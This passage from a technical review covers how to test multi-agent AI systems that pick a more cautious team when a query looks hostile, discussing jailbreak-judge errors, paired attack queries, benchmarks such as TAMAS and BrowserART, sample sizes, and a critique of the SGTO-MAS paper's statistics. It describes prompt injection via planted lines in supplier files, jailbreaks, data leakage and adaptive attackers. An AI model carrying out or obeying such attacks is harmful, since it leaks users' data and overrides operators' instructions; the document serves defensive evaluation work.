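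Some harms, such as an email that impersonates a vendor, can be identified only by reading the output. Most researchers use a language model to judge these outputs, and its judgments can be poor. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 outputs. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the successful attacks, but 16.5% of its flags were wrong. When three general-purpose models flagged an output, they were right 81–94% of the time, but they caught only 6–65% of the successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges did only slightly better than chance on average and tended to overstate how often attacks succeed. An operator therefore can't assume in advance whether a judge will overcount or undercount successful attacks.

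Judging errors also distort comparisons between teams. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 3% of failed ones. A team with a true attack success rate of 5% will appear to have 7.4%, and one with 31% will appear to have 30.0%, so a sixfold difference shrinks to a fourfold one. The operator can correct for this:

true rate = (measured rate − w) / (c − w)

where c is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches and w is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. People need to label a sample of runs from each configuration to estimate c and w, since a judge may read a single agent's log more accurately than five agents' messages. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting for precision, the share of flags that are right. But precision depends on how many attacks succeed. In this example it is 61% for the safer team and 93%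 for the other, so one precision figure can't correct both.

Hagag and colleagues had two researchers inspect the results that a model marked as doubtful. They fixed 15 scoring errors and made 20 corrections to the scorer. A spot-check of 10% of the remaining logs then found discrepancies in 7% of them. Not every discrepancy would change whether an attack counts as complete, but 7% is larger than many of the gaps between the configurations they tested.

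### Building the queries

The test needs harmless, hostile and ambiguous queries. The ambiguous ones matter most, because distinguishing a request for a freight summary from a request for ransomware is little evidence that a detector works well.

A good way to build test cases is in pairs. In one pair, the same employee forwards the same supplier's file with "please deal with this", once with a planted line in the file and once without. In another, a genuine vendor and somebody pretending to be one might each ask for an email to a manager about project details. The tester knows which case in each pair is the attack, even if the text hardly shows it.

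Pairs also prevent a detector from separating hostile queries from harmless ones by their source alone, which it could do if the two kinds came from different collections. The BrowserART test has this weakness because the harmful tasks came from the original benchmark, while Hagag and colleagues wrote the harmless ones themselves as instructions for navigating mock websites.

The detector must work from the text and files that it would see in real use. If the test instead sets the threat score from each query's label, it measures only how the policy would perform with a perfect detector.

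The operator then splits the queries into three separate parts for setting the detector's threshold, choosing the configurations and running the final test. Rewordings of the same attack should stay in the same part, or the final test will partly measure memorization of attacks from the other two parts.

### Running the queries and reporting the results

The simplest approach is to run every query on every candidate configuration, several times each because models' outputs vary, and store the results. The operator can then calculate what any policy would have achieved by looking up the results for the configuration it would have chosen for each query. Two configurations, 1,000 queries and three repeats take 6,000 runs, which can be reused to compare any policies that choose between those two configurations. The method doesn't work if the system changes configuration halfway through a task,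 updates trust scores or faces an attacker who adapts, so those cases need live runs.

The stored team choices are also useful when an operator later rewrites the agents' instructions. The operator should reuse the same choice for each query when comparing the old and new instructions, because otherwise a change in routing could look like an improvement in the agents. Lin, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test in *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?*, for repairs to a model that compresses images. They keep the compression level chosen for each image fixed while comparing the old model with the new one.

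The report should give the detector's recall and false-alarm rate for each kind of attack, and the configuration the policy chose at each true threat level. A detector can score hostile queries higher than benign ones, but if none of the scores crosses the threshold, the policy never adapts. The report should then give the attack success rate, the benign success rate, the delay and the cost.

The test must count the detector's own delay and cost. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) describes a program in a different field that uses a few trial runs on each routing problem to decide which problems should get more computation. Counting those trial runs against the budget cut the gain to about a third of its original size. Using a second language model to read every attachment and estimate the threat could remove a similar share of the adaptive policy's benefit.

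### Reweighting, then letting the attacker adapt

A test set may be half hostile so that it contains enough attacks to measure, which is a larger share than in real traffic. The operator should therefore measure the attack success rate and the success rate on benign queries separately, then combine them for several plausible shares of hostile queries, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

The test should also state its mix of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the chance of success over a stated distribution of attackers' goals. Without that distribution, the rate has no clear meaning. Suppose one team has an attack success rate of 2% for jailbreaks and 20% for planted instructions, and another has 10% and 8%. With equal numbers of each attack, the second team looks safer, at 9% against 11%. If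 jailbreaks make up 80% of real attacks, the first is safer, at 5.6% against 9.6%.

Next, an attacking model should get repeated tries at the complete system, including the detector. Jain and colleagues showed that attackers learn from their failures, so the test results should include the success rate after each number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing a success rate for single attempts with one that counts any success among many. Every policy should therefore face the same attacker with the same number of tries.

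The test needs more than one attacking model. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them alone, although the three together also had three times as many attempts.

### What to compare the policy with

| Alternative | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Always conservative | Whether the extra harmless tasks completed justify the extra attacks that succeed |
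| Always exploratory | How much harm the policy prevents |
| Best single fixed configuration | Whether choosing for each query is worthwhile at all |
| Shuffled-threat control | Whether the threat estimate helps, or only the more frequent use of a small team |
| The same policy given the true labels | How much a better detector could add |

The shuffled control uses each configuration exactly as often as the policy does, but assigns it to queries at random. Let r be the detector's recall, f its false-alarm rate and π the share of queries that are hostile. The policy sends a share s = πr + (1 − π)f of all queries to the conservative team, so the control sends that share of the hostile ones there too. If a₁ and a₂ are the attack success rates of the exploratory and conservative teams, the policy's rate is lower than the control's by

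(r − s)(a₁ − a₂) = (1 − π)(r − f)(a₁ − a₂)

This is zero if the detector flags hostile and harmless queries equally often, or if the two teams are equally safe. The formula assumes that the queries the detector misses are typical of hostile queries, which may not be true.

*FlexVDR* (2026) shows why the control is worth running. It searches images of documents and chooses how detailed a representation to use for each query. With one model, its choices scored 0.53 percentage points higher than the same choices shuffled among the queries. With the other two models, the difference was about zero, so choosing query by query added almost nothing. Each result came from a single shuffle, but an operator with stored results for every team can calculate the average over all possible shuffles.

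Picking teams uniformly at random is a poor baseline because a router could beat it just by using a better option more often. When *FlexVDR* picked teams this way, the most detailed option handled under 1% of queries, whereas the trained router used it for 28% to 84%.

The best fixed configuration is often the hardest alternative to beat. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routers, which choose a language model for each query, and several recent ones, including commercial products, failed to beat a simple baseline reliably. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores as 48.8 for a random choice, 68.0 for the best single model and 71.9 for the best router. Another router scored 61.3, well below the best single model.

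In the same results, picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight scored 73.1, while picking, for each question, a model that happened to get it right scored 91.6. The second score includes luck that no router could predict. A version of the policy given the true labels for which queries are hostile is more like the first, and is a more realistic ceiling.

Comparing the real policy with the true-label version also shows how much an adaptive attacker gains by fooling the detector, because rewording a query can't change its true label.

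### A worked example

Hagag and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on BrowserART provide enough numbers to try this out. The exploratory team is the star with four specialists, which completed 31% of the harmful tasks and 97.6% of the harmless ones. The conservative team is the orchestrator with one executor that follows a detailed plan, which completed 5% and 92.9%. Suppose the detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 10% of queries are hostile. For 1,000 queries, the policy makes these choices:

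| True threat | Exploratory team | Conservative team |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless | 855 | 45 |

The policy's attack success rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 31% = 10.2%, and its benign success rate is 0.05 × 92.9% + 0.95 × 97.6% = 97.4%. The shuffled control sends 125 of the 1,000 queries to the conservative team regardless of threat level, so its attack success rate is 0.125 × 5% + 0.875 × 31% = 27.8%.

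The table also includes a mesh of four specialists with shared memory, which was one of the best fixed configurations on this benchmark. The third column counts partly completed attacks as well.

| Policy | Harm completed | Any harmful action | Harmless tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exploratory | 31.0% | 53.0% | 97.6% |
| Always conservative | 5.0% | 7.0% | 92.9% |
| Threat-adaptive | 10.2% | 16.2% | 97.4% |
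| Shuffled control | 27.8% | 47.3% | 97.0% |
| Given the true labels | 5.0% | 7.0% | 97.6% |
| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0% | 20.0% | 97.6% |
| Threat-adaptive, with the mesh as exploratory team | 5.6% | 9.6% | 97.4% |

The threat signal helps, since the policy's attack success rate is 17.6 points below the shuffled control's. The control has to use the realistic mix of queries, because on a test set that is half hostile, the policy would use the conservative team much more often and the control's attack success rate would fall to 20.0%.

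Even so, the mesh does better than the policy without estimating anything. To beat the mesh's 8%, the policy needs 31 − 26r < 8, which means a recall r above 88.5%. The policy can't beat the mesh on harmless tasks, because the exploratory team only equals the mesh there and every false alarm lowers the policy's average.

If partly completed attacks count as harm, the result reverses. The policy then has a harm rate of 16.2%, compared with 20% for the mesh, and needs a recall of only 72% to beat it. An operator who chose the definition after seeing the results could report either the policy or the mesh as better.

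It may be more useful to pair the detector with a better exploratory team. With the mesh in that role, the policy completes 5.6% of attacks and 97.4% of harmless tasks. The apparent improvement over the mesh alone depends on the difference between five and eight completed attacks out of 100, which could easily be chance.

The mesh's figures may also overstate its performance, because it is among the best of 13 configurations and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. The mesh completed 41 of the 42 harmless tasks with shared memory, but only 34 with private memory. The operator should therefore choose the best fixed configuration on one set of queries and test it on another. For GPT-5.4, the mesh with shared memory completed none of the harmful tasks and all of the harmless ones, so no policy could improve on it in this test.

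The only reason to use the exploratory star is its higher success rate on benign tasks, but it completed only two more than the conservative team (41 out of 42 against 39). If the two teams are really equally good at harmless work, the best policy is to use the conservative one every time.

If the gap is real, the choice depends on how common attacks are. These figures compare the original policy with always using the conservative team, for 10,000 queries:

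| Hostile queries | Extra successful attacks under the policy | Extra harmless tasks completed under the policy | Tasks gained per extra attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | 407 | 8 |
| 1% | 5.2 | 448 | 86 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 452 | 870 |

A stolen customer table surely does the firm more harm than eight failed office tasks, so the firm should always use the conservative team if 10% of traffic is hostile. If only 0.1% is hostile, the adaptive policy might be worth the risk, provided a typical attack does little damage.

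### When the detector and the agents miss the same attacks

The 10.2% figure is based on the assumption that attacks the detector misses are no more likely than others to succeed. That may well be wrong, because a request that avoids suspicious words could evade the detector and also fail to trigger a refusal from the agents.

Suppose there are 100 attacks, of which 31 would succeed against the exploratory team, and the detector misses 20. If those 20 are all among the 31, they all succeed. The conservative team could fail on another five, which would bring the policy's attack success rate to 25%. That is slightly better than the shuffled control's rate but three times the mesh's. If the detector instead misses only attacks that the exploratory team would refuse, the policy's rate is at most 5%.

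The operator can check whether the missed attacks are typical by looking up how often they succeeded against the exploratory team. This requires stored results for each query, because published averages don't separate the missed attacks from the rest. The operator can also run a control that shuffles the policy's choices among the hostile queries only. Recall stays at 80%, so the control should match the policy if the misses are typical. If the control does better, the detector is missing the attacks for which the choice of team matters most.

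### How many queries are enough

Only the queries on which two policies get different results help show which is better. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact paired test needs at least six such queries, all favouring the same policy, to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the policies were equally good, the chance of all six favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. With two queries, as in the benign gap, it would be 50%.

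A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. Many methods for calculating one are unreliable for small samples of yes-or-no results, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses the Bonett–Price interval. This method adds two imaginary queries before calculating the difference, one that only the star completed and one that only the conservative team completed. If the star completed every harmless task that the conservative team did, plus two more, the interval for its advantage would run from −4 to +13 percentage points.

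The policy's attack success rate has three sources of uncertainty: the recall and the rates of the two teams. If the operator measures each on a separate set of attacks, the variance is

(a₁ − a₂)² × r(1 − r)/n + r² × a₂(1 − a₂)/n + (1 − r)² × a₁(1 − a₁)/n

With 100 attacks for each, the 95% interval around 10.2% runs from about 6% to 15%, which includes the mesh's 8%. Extra test runs are most useful for the conservative team, which contributes more than half of the variance because it handles 80% of the attacks.

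To plan a test, the operator can use the formula for paired yes-or-no results that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends:

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and ρ is the correlation between the policies' results on the same query. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

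| Comparison | Rates | Queries needed, ρ = 0 | Queries needed, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and shuffled control, attacks | 10.2% and 27.8% | 75 | 40 |
| Exploratory and conservative teams, harmless tasks | 97.6% and 92.9% | 310 | 175 |
| Policy and mesh, attacks | 10.2% and 8.0% | 2,680 | 1,350 |

Fewer than 100 attacks are enough to show that the threat signal has an effect. An operator deciding whether to build the policy needs to know whether it is better or worse than a good fixed configuration, and showing that takes well over a thousand attacks.

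Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking a sample size from a calculator for unpaired data and multiplying it by (1 − ρ). With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala compares, this gives about half the number of queries needed.

The policy's completion rate on harmless tasks is about 0.24 percentage points lower than the exploratory team's, and detecting that loss directly would take at least 3,300 tasks. An easier way is to calculate it as the false-alarm rate multiplied by the gap between the two teams' completion rates, which works if the flagged tasks are typical. The operator can estimate the false-alarm rate by scanning thousands of old harmless queries without running any agents.

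These sample sizes assume that the queries are independent. Ten rewordings of one attack are less informative than ten different attacks. If the operator writes ten versions each of 40 attacks, and results for versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 queries provide only as much information as about 108 independent ones. *OpenGameEval* (2026) has 84 programming tasks set in 11 shared game worlds, so it also recalculates its intervals by resampling whole worlds. An operator can likewise resample whole attacks, or whole websites in a browser test. Comparing two systems task by task makes smaller differences detectable. *OpenGameEval* could typically detect a difference of 9.2 points between two models this way, but needed 18.3 points when it compared only their averages.

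A small test that finds no difference doesn't show that two policies are equally good, as *BudgetBench* (2026) points out. Before claiming that a policy does no real damage to harmless work, the operator should decide how large a loss is acceptable. If the limit is one percentage point, the whole confidence interval for the change in performance has to be above −1 point. Some comparisons will remain undecided, and *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) sensibly reports these as unresolved instead of naming a winner.

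### Which benchmarks can serve

No benchmark covered here was built to test a threat-adaptive policy, but several provide useful parts. Hagag and colleagues have released their adaptations of BrowserART, RedCode-Gen and OS-Harm, which can run the same task on 13 configurations. Kavathekar and colleagues' TAMAS covers more kinds of attack. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) presents b³, a benchmark built from attacks collected from players of a hacking game. Jain and colleagues' benchmark includes an attacker that adapts.

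| Benchmark | Size | Useful for | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART, adapted | 100 harmful tasks, 42 harmless | Hostile users, many configurations | Planted instructions, enough harmless tasks |
| RedCode-Gen, adapted | 160 harmful, 50 harmless | Requests for malicious code | Difficulty for strong models, a check that the code runs |
| OS-Harm, adapted | 44 harmful, 50 harmless | Misuse of a desktop computer | Enough tasks, harmless tasks that weaker models can do |
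| TAMAS | 300 attacks, 100 harmless | Planted instructions, compromised agents | Attacks visible in the query, a large pool of agents |
| b³ | 194,331 collected attacks, ten applications at three defence levels | Testing which model to use | Whole teams of agents |
| Jain and colleagues | 21 scenarios | Attackers who learn from failure | Teams, working tools |

In the first three benchmarks, every attack comes from the user, so they can't test the case of the supplier's file. With GPT-4o, OS-Harm also can't show how much caution reduces the completion of harmless tasks, because the model completed at most one of the 50 in any configuration. GPT-5.4 completed between 4% and 50% of them, so the benchmark is more useful with newer models. On RedCode-Gen, GPT-5.4 refuses nearly everything harmful, so all policies look equally safe.

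TAMAS looks more promising, but a policy that reads only the user's query could detect at most a third of its attacks. Only direct injection and impersonation, which make up 100 of the 300 attacks, change what the user writes. In the other four attack types, the query is an ordinary request and the hostile instruction is in a tool's output or an agent's own instructions. TAMAS is therefore a poor test of the configuration a system chooses from the query, though it is a good way to test whether the system can revise that choice during a task.

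TAMAS also adds special attack tools to the agents' normal ones, and it counts a direct injection as successful if an agent calls the tool named in the injection. A direct injection therefore cannot succeed against a conservative team that never receives the attack tool. The tester should decide beforehand whether to give that team the tool, because the test measures the agents' resistance to instructions only if they have it, and otherwise measures the effect of removing tools.

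b³ isolates single calls to a model. Its attacks could help to train or test a detector, but the results don't show what happens once one agent passes the text to another. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) is a newer benchmark for exploits of the protocols that agents use to communicate over long tasks. Such attacks may begin after the system has picked its team, so they too would mainly test later checks.

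Even a benchmark with several agents may not show that their interaction matters, because an attack that succeeds against a team might have succeeded against any of its members alone. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 44 evaluations and benchmarks for multi-agent security and list isolating the effects of interaction as an open problem. They suggest removing the connection between agents and checking whether the failure persists. This is another reason to include a single agent among the fixed configurations when testing a threat-adaptive policy.

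An operator will probably have to write the ambiguous pairs, since none of these benchmarks is built around them. For the office assistant, a realistic test could use TAMAS's attack types, put the planted instructions into copies of real suppliers' files, and give the agents a fake customer table and a mail server that delivers nothing. If one customer's name in the table appears nowhere else, a program can check for leaks by searching the undelivered mail for that name, although it would also have to look for encoded versions.

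## What the published test of threat adaptation shows

Jamshidi's experiment with SGTO-MAS appears to be the only published test of a policy that picks its team of agents based on each query's threat level. One of its three research questions was whether high-risk queries lead to more conservative configurations with lower exposure, while low-risk queries allow broader exploration. The paper never compares the teams chosen for the two kinds of query, but its summary statistics tightly limit how much those teams could have differed.

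### The set-up

The test used 250 benign and 250 adversarial queries. The adversarial queries covered prompt injection, jailbreaks, hallucination propagation, tool misuse and data leakage. The pool of 20 agents ran on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 3 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Each query's threat value came from its assigned category, so the test is a fair way to study the selection step alone. If the system fails to adapt, a poor detector can't be the cause.

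Agents in every team had some protection. Jamshidi's sample instructions tell reasoners to ignore unsafe instructions embedded in a query and tell tool agents to reject requests that involve unsafe tool use or data leakage.

### Four agents against twenty

Jamshidi compared SGTO-MAS with random selection, using all 20 agents, a debate between agents, and set-ups modelled on AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

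| Method | Accuracy | Risk index | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTO-MAS | 0.842 | 0.301 | 24.1 s |
| All 20 agents | 0.840 | 0.389 | 36.2 s |
| Debate | 0.803 | 0.372 | 29.1 s |
| CAMEL-style | 0.798 | 0.385 | 28.1 s |
| AutoGen-style | 0.781 | 0.412 | 27.5 s |
| Random selection | 0.745 | 0.498 | 22.8 s |

SGTO-MAS used about four agents per query and took a third less time than using all 20 agents. The two differed in accuracy by only 0.002, or one query in 500. SGTO-MAS got about 48 more queries right than random selection did, a difference too large to be chance.

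It isn't clear what accuracy means in this test. Jamshidi defines nine metrics, but accuracy isn't one of them, and the paper lists "external correctness labels" as future work. For an adversarial query, a correct response might be a refusal, or an answer to the harmless part of the request.

The paper also reports a "decision score", which combines trust, agreement between the agents, answer quality and estimated risk. Using all the agents scored slightly higher than SGTO-MAS (0.532 against 0.528). But the score is a poor measure of how good the answers were, because Jamshidi fixed the quality value at 0.5 in every run. The rest of the score is mostly trust and agreement. The paper reports a correlation of 0.982 between the score and trust as a finding, but this is partly built in because trust is one of the score's ingredients.

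The table lacks an important comparison, with a static selection rule. Jamshidi tested one and reported a decision score of 0.510, but published no accuracy or risk figures for it. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether choosing a team for each query was any better than using one good team of four every time.

### How much the teams changed

The 500 runs produced 2,021 agent outputs, and every run used at least four agents. Four agents per run would have produced 2,000 outputs, so only 21 came from additional agents. The largest team had six agents, which accounts for two of those 21, so at most 20 runs used more than four agents.

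At least 230 of the 250 benign queries therefore got exactly four agents. Even if all the extra agents had gone to benign queries, those queries would have averaged 4.08 agents, compared with 4.00 for the adversarial ones. The policy didn't assemble a broad team in response to a low threat, which fits an objective that doesn't reward breadth.

A team can become more conservative without shrinking, by swapping in agents that are more trusted or less vulnerable. The paper doesn't report trust separately for benign and adversarial queries either, but its overall figures limit how far the two could differ. Trust per run averaged 0.4058, with a minimum of 0.4000. If every benign query had the minimum, the adversarial half would have averaged 0.4116, so the gap between the two halves can't be more than about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

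The paper reports that exposure varied across runs with a standard deviation of 0.0012. When two groups of equal size are combined, the standard deviation of the whole is at least half the gap between their averages. The gap in average exposure was therefore at most about 0.0024.

| Measure | Average over all runs | Largest possible gap between benign and adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the team | 4.04 | 0.08 |
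| Trust | 0.406 | 0.012 |
| Variety among the agents | 0.514 | 0.001 |
| Exposure | 0.109 | 0.002 |

The exposure figure is the strangest, because it differed by at most 2% between the adversarial and benign halves of the queries. Exposure rises in proportion to the threat estimates, so if adversarial queries had estimates four times as high as benign ones, the same team would have four times the exposure on them.

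The threat values may have been almost the same for both halves, in which case the experiment hardly tested adaptation. Or the recorded exposure may reflect only the agents' vulnerabilities and not the query's threat, which would mean that the policy picked equally vulnerable teams for both kinds of query. The remaining possibility is that the policy offset each rise in threat almost exactly by choosing less vulnerable agents. That would be impressive adaptation, but it seems very unlikely because the search was not designed to keep exposure constant.

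The mix of roles may have adapted slightly to the threat. Every team had one verifier and one tool agent. Teams also averaged 1.54 reasoners and 0.5 planners, so a typical team had one reasoner plus either a planner or a second reasoner, each in about half the runs. Half the queries were adversarial, so the choice between the two could conceivably have depended on the threat. Jamshidi attributes the variation to what each query required and doesn't break it down by threat. Even if the choice did depend on the threat, the paper gives no evidence on whether a planner or a second reasoner is safer.

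The paper also describes a "low-risk" configuration with four agents, a "balanced" one with 4.04 and a "high-performance" one with six. These labels refer to the team's risk index and score and don't indicate which queries each team handled, so they aren't evidence of adaptation. The balanced configuration is the average of all 500 runs. The high-performance one has the highest objective value of any run, so it may describe a single query.

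### The one figure for low and high threat

Jamshidi reports a separate result for threat level only in a sensitivity analysis. Moving between low and high query risk changed the decision score by 0.012, about as much as changing two settings that a designer would hope make no difference. Changing the objective's weights by 10% changed the score by 0.010, and running the search with 15 or 25 candidate teams instead of the usual 20 changed it by 0.008.

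Jamshidi interprets the 0.012 change in the score as a sign that risky queries went to conservative, trusted teams. But the score describes the response and includes estimated risk as one of its terms, so it could change by that much with exactly the same agents.

The figure can't come from comparing the two halves of the main experiment, either. No run scored below 0.5250 and the average was 0.5281, so the average scores of the benign and adversarial halves can't have differed by more than 0.0062. The figure presumably comes from extra runs in which Jamshidi raised and lowered the threat, but the paper doesn't describe them.

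The same limit applies to the results on attacks. Jamshidi reports that prompt injection lowered the score by 0.015, jailbreaks by 0.018, hallucination propagation by 0.012 and tool misuse by 0.020. Those drops are too big to be differences between the adversarial and benign queries in the main runs, so they must have been measured against some other baseline.

A robustness test came closer to manipulating the threat directly by inflating the risk by 20%. The score then rose by 3.2% and the objective fell by 3.3%. The paper gives only these scores, though a list of the agents chosen before and after would have been very informative.

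### Why the risk index isn't an attack success rate

The main security result appears to be a 23% fall in the risk index, from 0.389 to 0.301. This does not mean that 23% fewer attacks succeeded.

The index seems to be the sum of hallucination risk (0.100), tool-misuse risk (0.040), leakage risk (0.050) and exposure (0.109). The method's formulas use only the agents' fixed ratings and the query's threat estimates. If the experiment followed them, the program could calculate the whole index before any agent read the query, so a team that emailed the customer table to a stranger would have the same index as an identical team that refused.

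Jamshidi defines an attack as successful if the final response belongs to a set of unsafe responses, which includes leaks and overridden instructions, but the paper never reports how often this happened. For data leakage, the table of attack results gives the average risk index, 0.3000, instead of a count of leaks. The experiment therefore measured no security outcome by the standard of Yang and colleagues, who recommend that researchers state which property a system is meant to protect and verify that an attack violated it before they report a system-level risk.

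Comparing methods by the index also favors SGTO-MAS, because it searches for teams with low risk ratings and the alternatives don't. Suppose somebody gave each of the 20 agents a different rating at random, from 0.20 to 0.58 in steps of 0.02. The whole pool would average 0.39, while the four agents with the lowest ratings would average 0.23. A method that picked those four would appear to cut risk by 41%, although the ratings had nothing to do with safety. The index can be evidence of safety only if somebody has shown that agents with low ratings resist more attacks.

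The test that removed the risk modelling also doesn't show that adapting to the query helps, because it removed all the risk modelling at once, including penalties that are the same for every query. Without it, the decision score rose by 2.3%, from 0.528 to 0.540, and the risk index rose by 40%, from 0.30 to 0.42. The risk terms therefore affect which teams the program picks, and avoiding highly rated risks slightly lowers the score. But a policy that always avoided the riskiest agents, regardless of the threat, could produce the same result. Keeping the penalties but giving every query the average threat score would have isolated the effect of adaptation.

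The risk index rose by 8% when Jamshidi removed agents from the chosen teams, which is some evidence against the idea that fewer agents are safer. The increase may depend on which agents were removed, and losing a verifier could plausibly explain it, but the paper doesn't identify the removed agents.

### Numbers that don't fit together

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The reported maximums in any run were two reasoners, one verifier, one tool agent and one planner. A team could therefore have had at most five agents, but the largest team is reported to have had six.

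The figures for planners are impossible as they stand. Each team had either no planner or one, with an average of 0.5. Heathers, who developed a check for such data with Nick Brown, points out that the average of a yes-or-no variable determines its standard deviation. The formula, for an average of *p*, is

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p))

which gives 0.5 for the planners. Jamshidi reports 0.1, which would require a planner in about 1% or 99% of runs. The reasoners have the same problem, because a number that is always one or two and averages 1.54 also has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the paper gives 0.2. Rounding can't explain gaps of this size. Among the worked examples in scrutiny's *DEBIT* guide, which accompanies software for running this check, an average of 0.53 passes with a standard deviation of 0.50, and an average of 0.54 fails with 0.03.

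Accuracy can be checked in a similar way. If each of 500 answers is either right or wrong, the accuracy has to be a multiple of 0.002. The reported accuracies of 0.781, 0.803 and 0.745 aren't multiples of 0.002, although those for SGTO-MAS, CAMEL and the full team are. Partial credit or averaging over several passes could explain this, but the paper mentions neither.

The standard deviation the paper gives for the risk index, 0.0215, is also too large. The index is the sum of four parts, so its standard deviation can't exceed the total of theirs, which is 0.0045.

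Random selection's index of 0.498 is puzzling for a different reason. Randomly chosen teams should score close to the full pool's 0.389 if the index averages the agents' ratings, and lower if it sums them. The index in that comparison may include something from the agents' responses that the paper doesn't explain, which would also account for some of the extra spread.

*Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for checking published statistics, notes that an impossible average probably reflects carelessness and only rarely dishonesty. Errors like these still make it risky to rely on any single figure, including the ones behind the limits on trust and exposure above. The result for team size is more reliable because three separate figures agree. The 2,021 outputs over 500 runs come to 4.04 per run, the paper reports an average of 4.04, and the averages for the four roles add up to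 4.04.

### What the experiment does support

Jamshidi acknowledges several limitations. The models, instructions and attack patterns were fixed, and the kinds of risk and their weights were set in advance. Because the values for confidence and quality were constant, the study couldn't test whether the system can detect its own errors. Performance depended heavily on the step that combines the answers. Disrupting the agents' agreement lowered the score by 5.3%, the largest drop in the robustness tests, and raised the risk index by 15%. Jamshidi also cautions that the correlations don't establish causes, but doesn't list the missing breakdown by threat level as a limitation.

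The experiment gives some support to using small teams. Teams of about four agents, chosen with some care, were as accurate as teams of 20 and considerably faster, and the program found a valid team in all 500 runs. But these results support using a team of four on every query, and would do so equally if the threat score had played no part in the choice.

As of early December 2026, the paper seems to have no replication, public code or revised version. Yang and colleagues' review of 197 works, published in September, cites SGTO-MAS once, in a list of defences, and doesn't discuss its results. Their audit of 44 evaluations leaves it out, but the audit covers only works whose main contribution is an evaluation, so the omission isn't a criticism.

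Anyone repeating the test could start from TAMAS, whose code and data Kavathekar and colleagues have released. The new test would at least record whether attacks succeed, instead of relying on the risk index.

Jamshidi's logs may already contain a quicker answer. They include the threat score, the selected agents and the trust scores for every run. Sorting those 500 records by threat score would show whether the threat varied at all and whether riskier queries got different agents.
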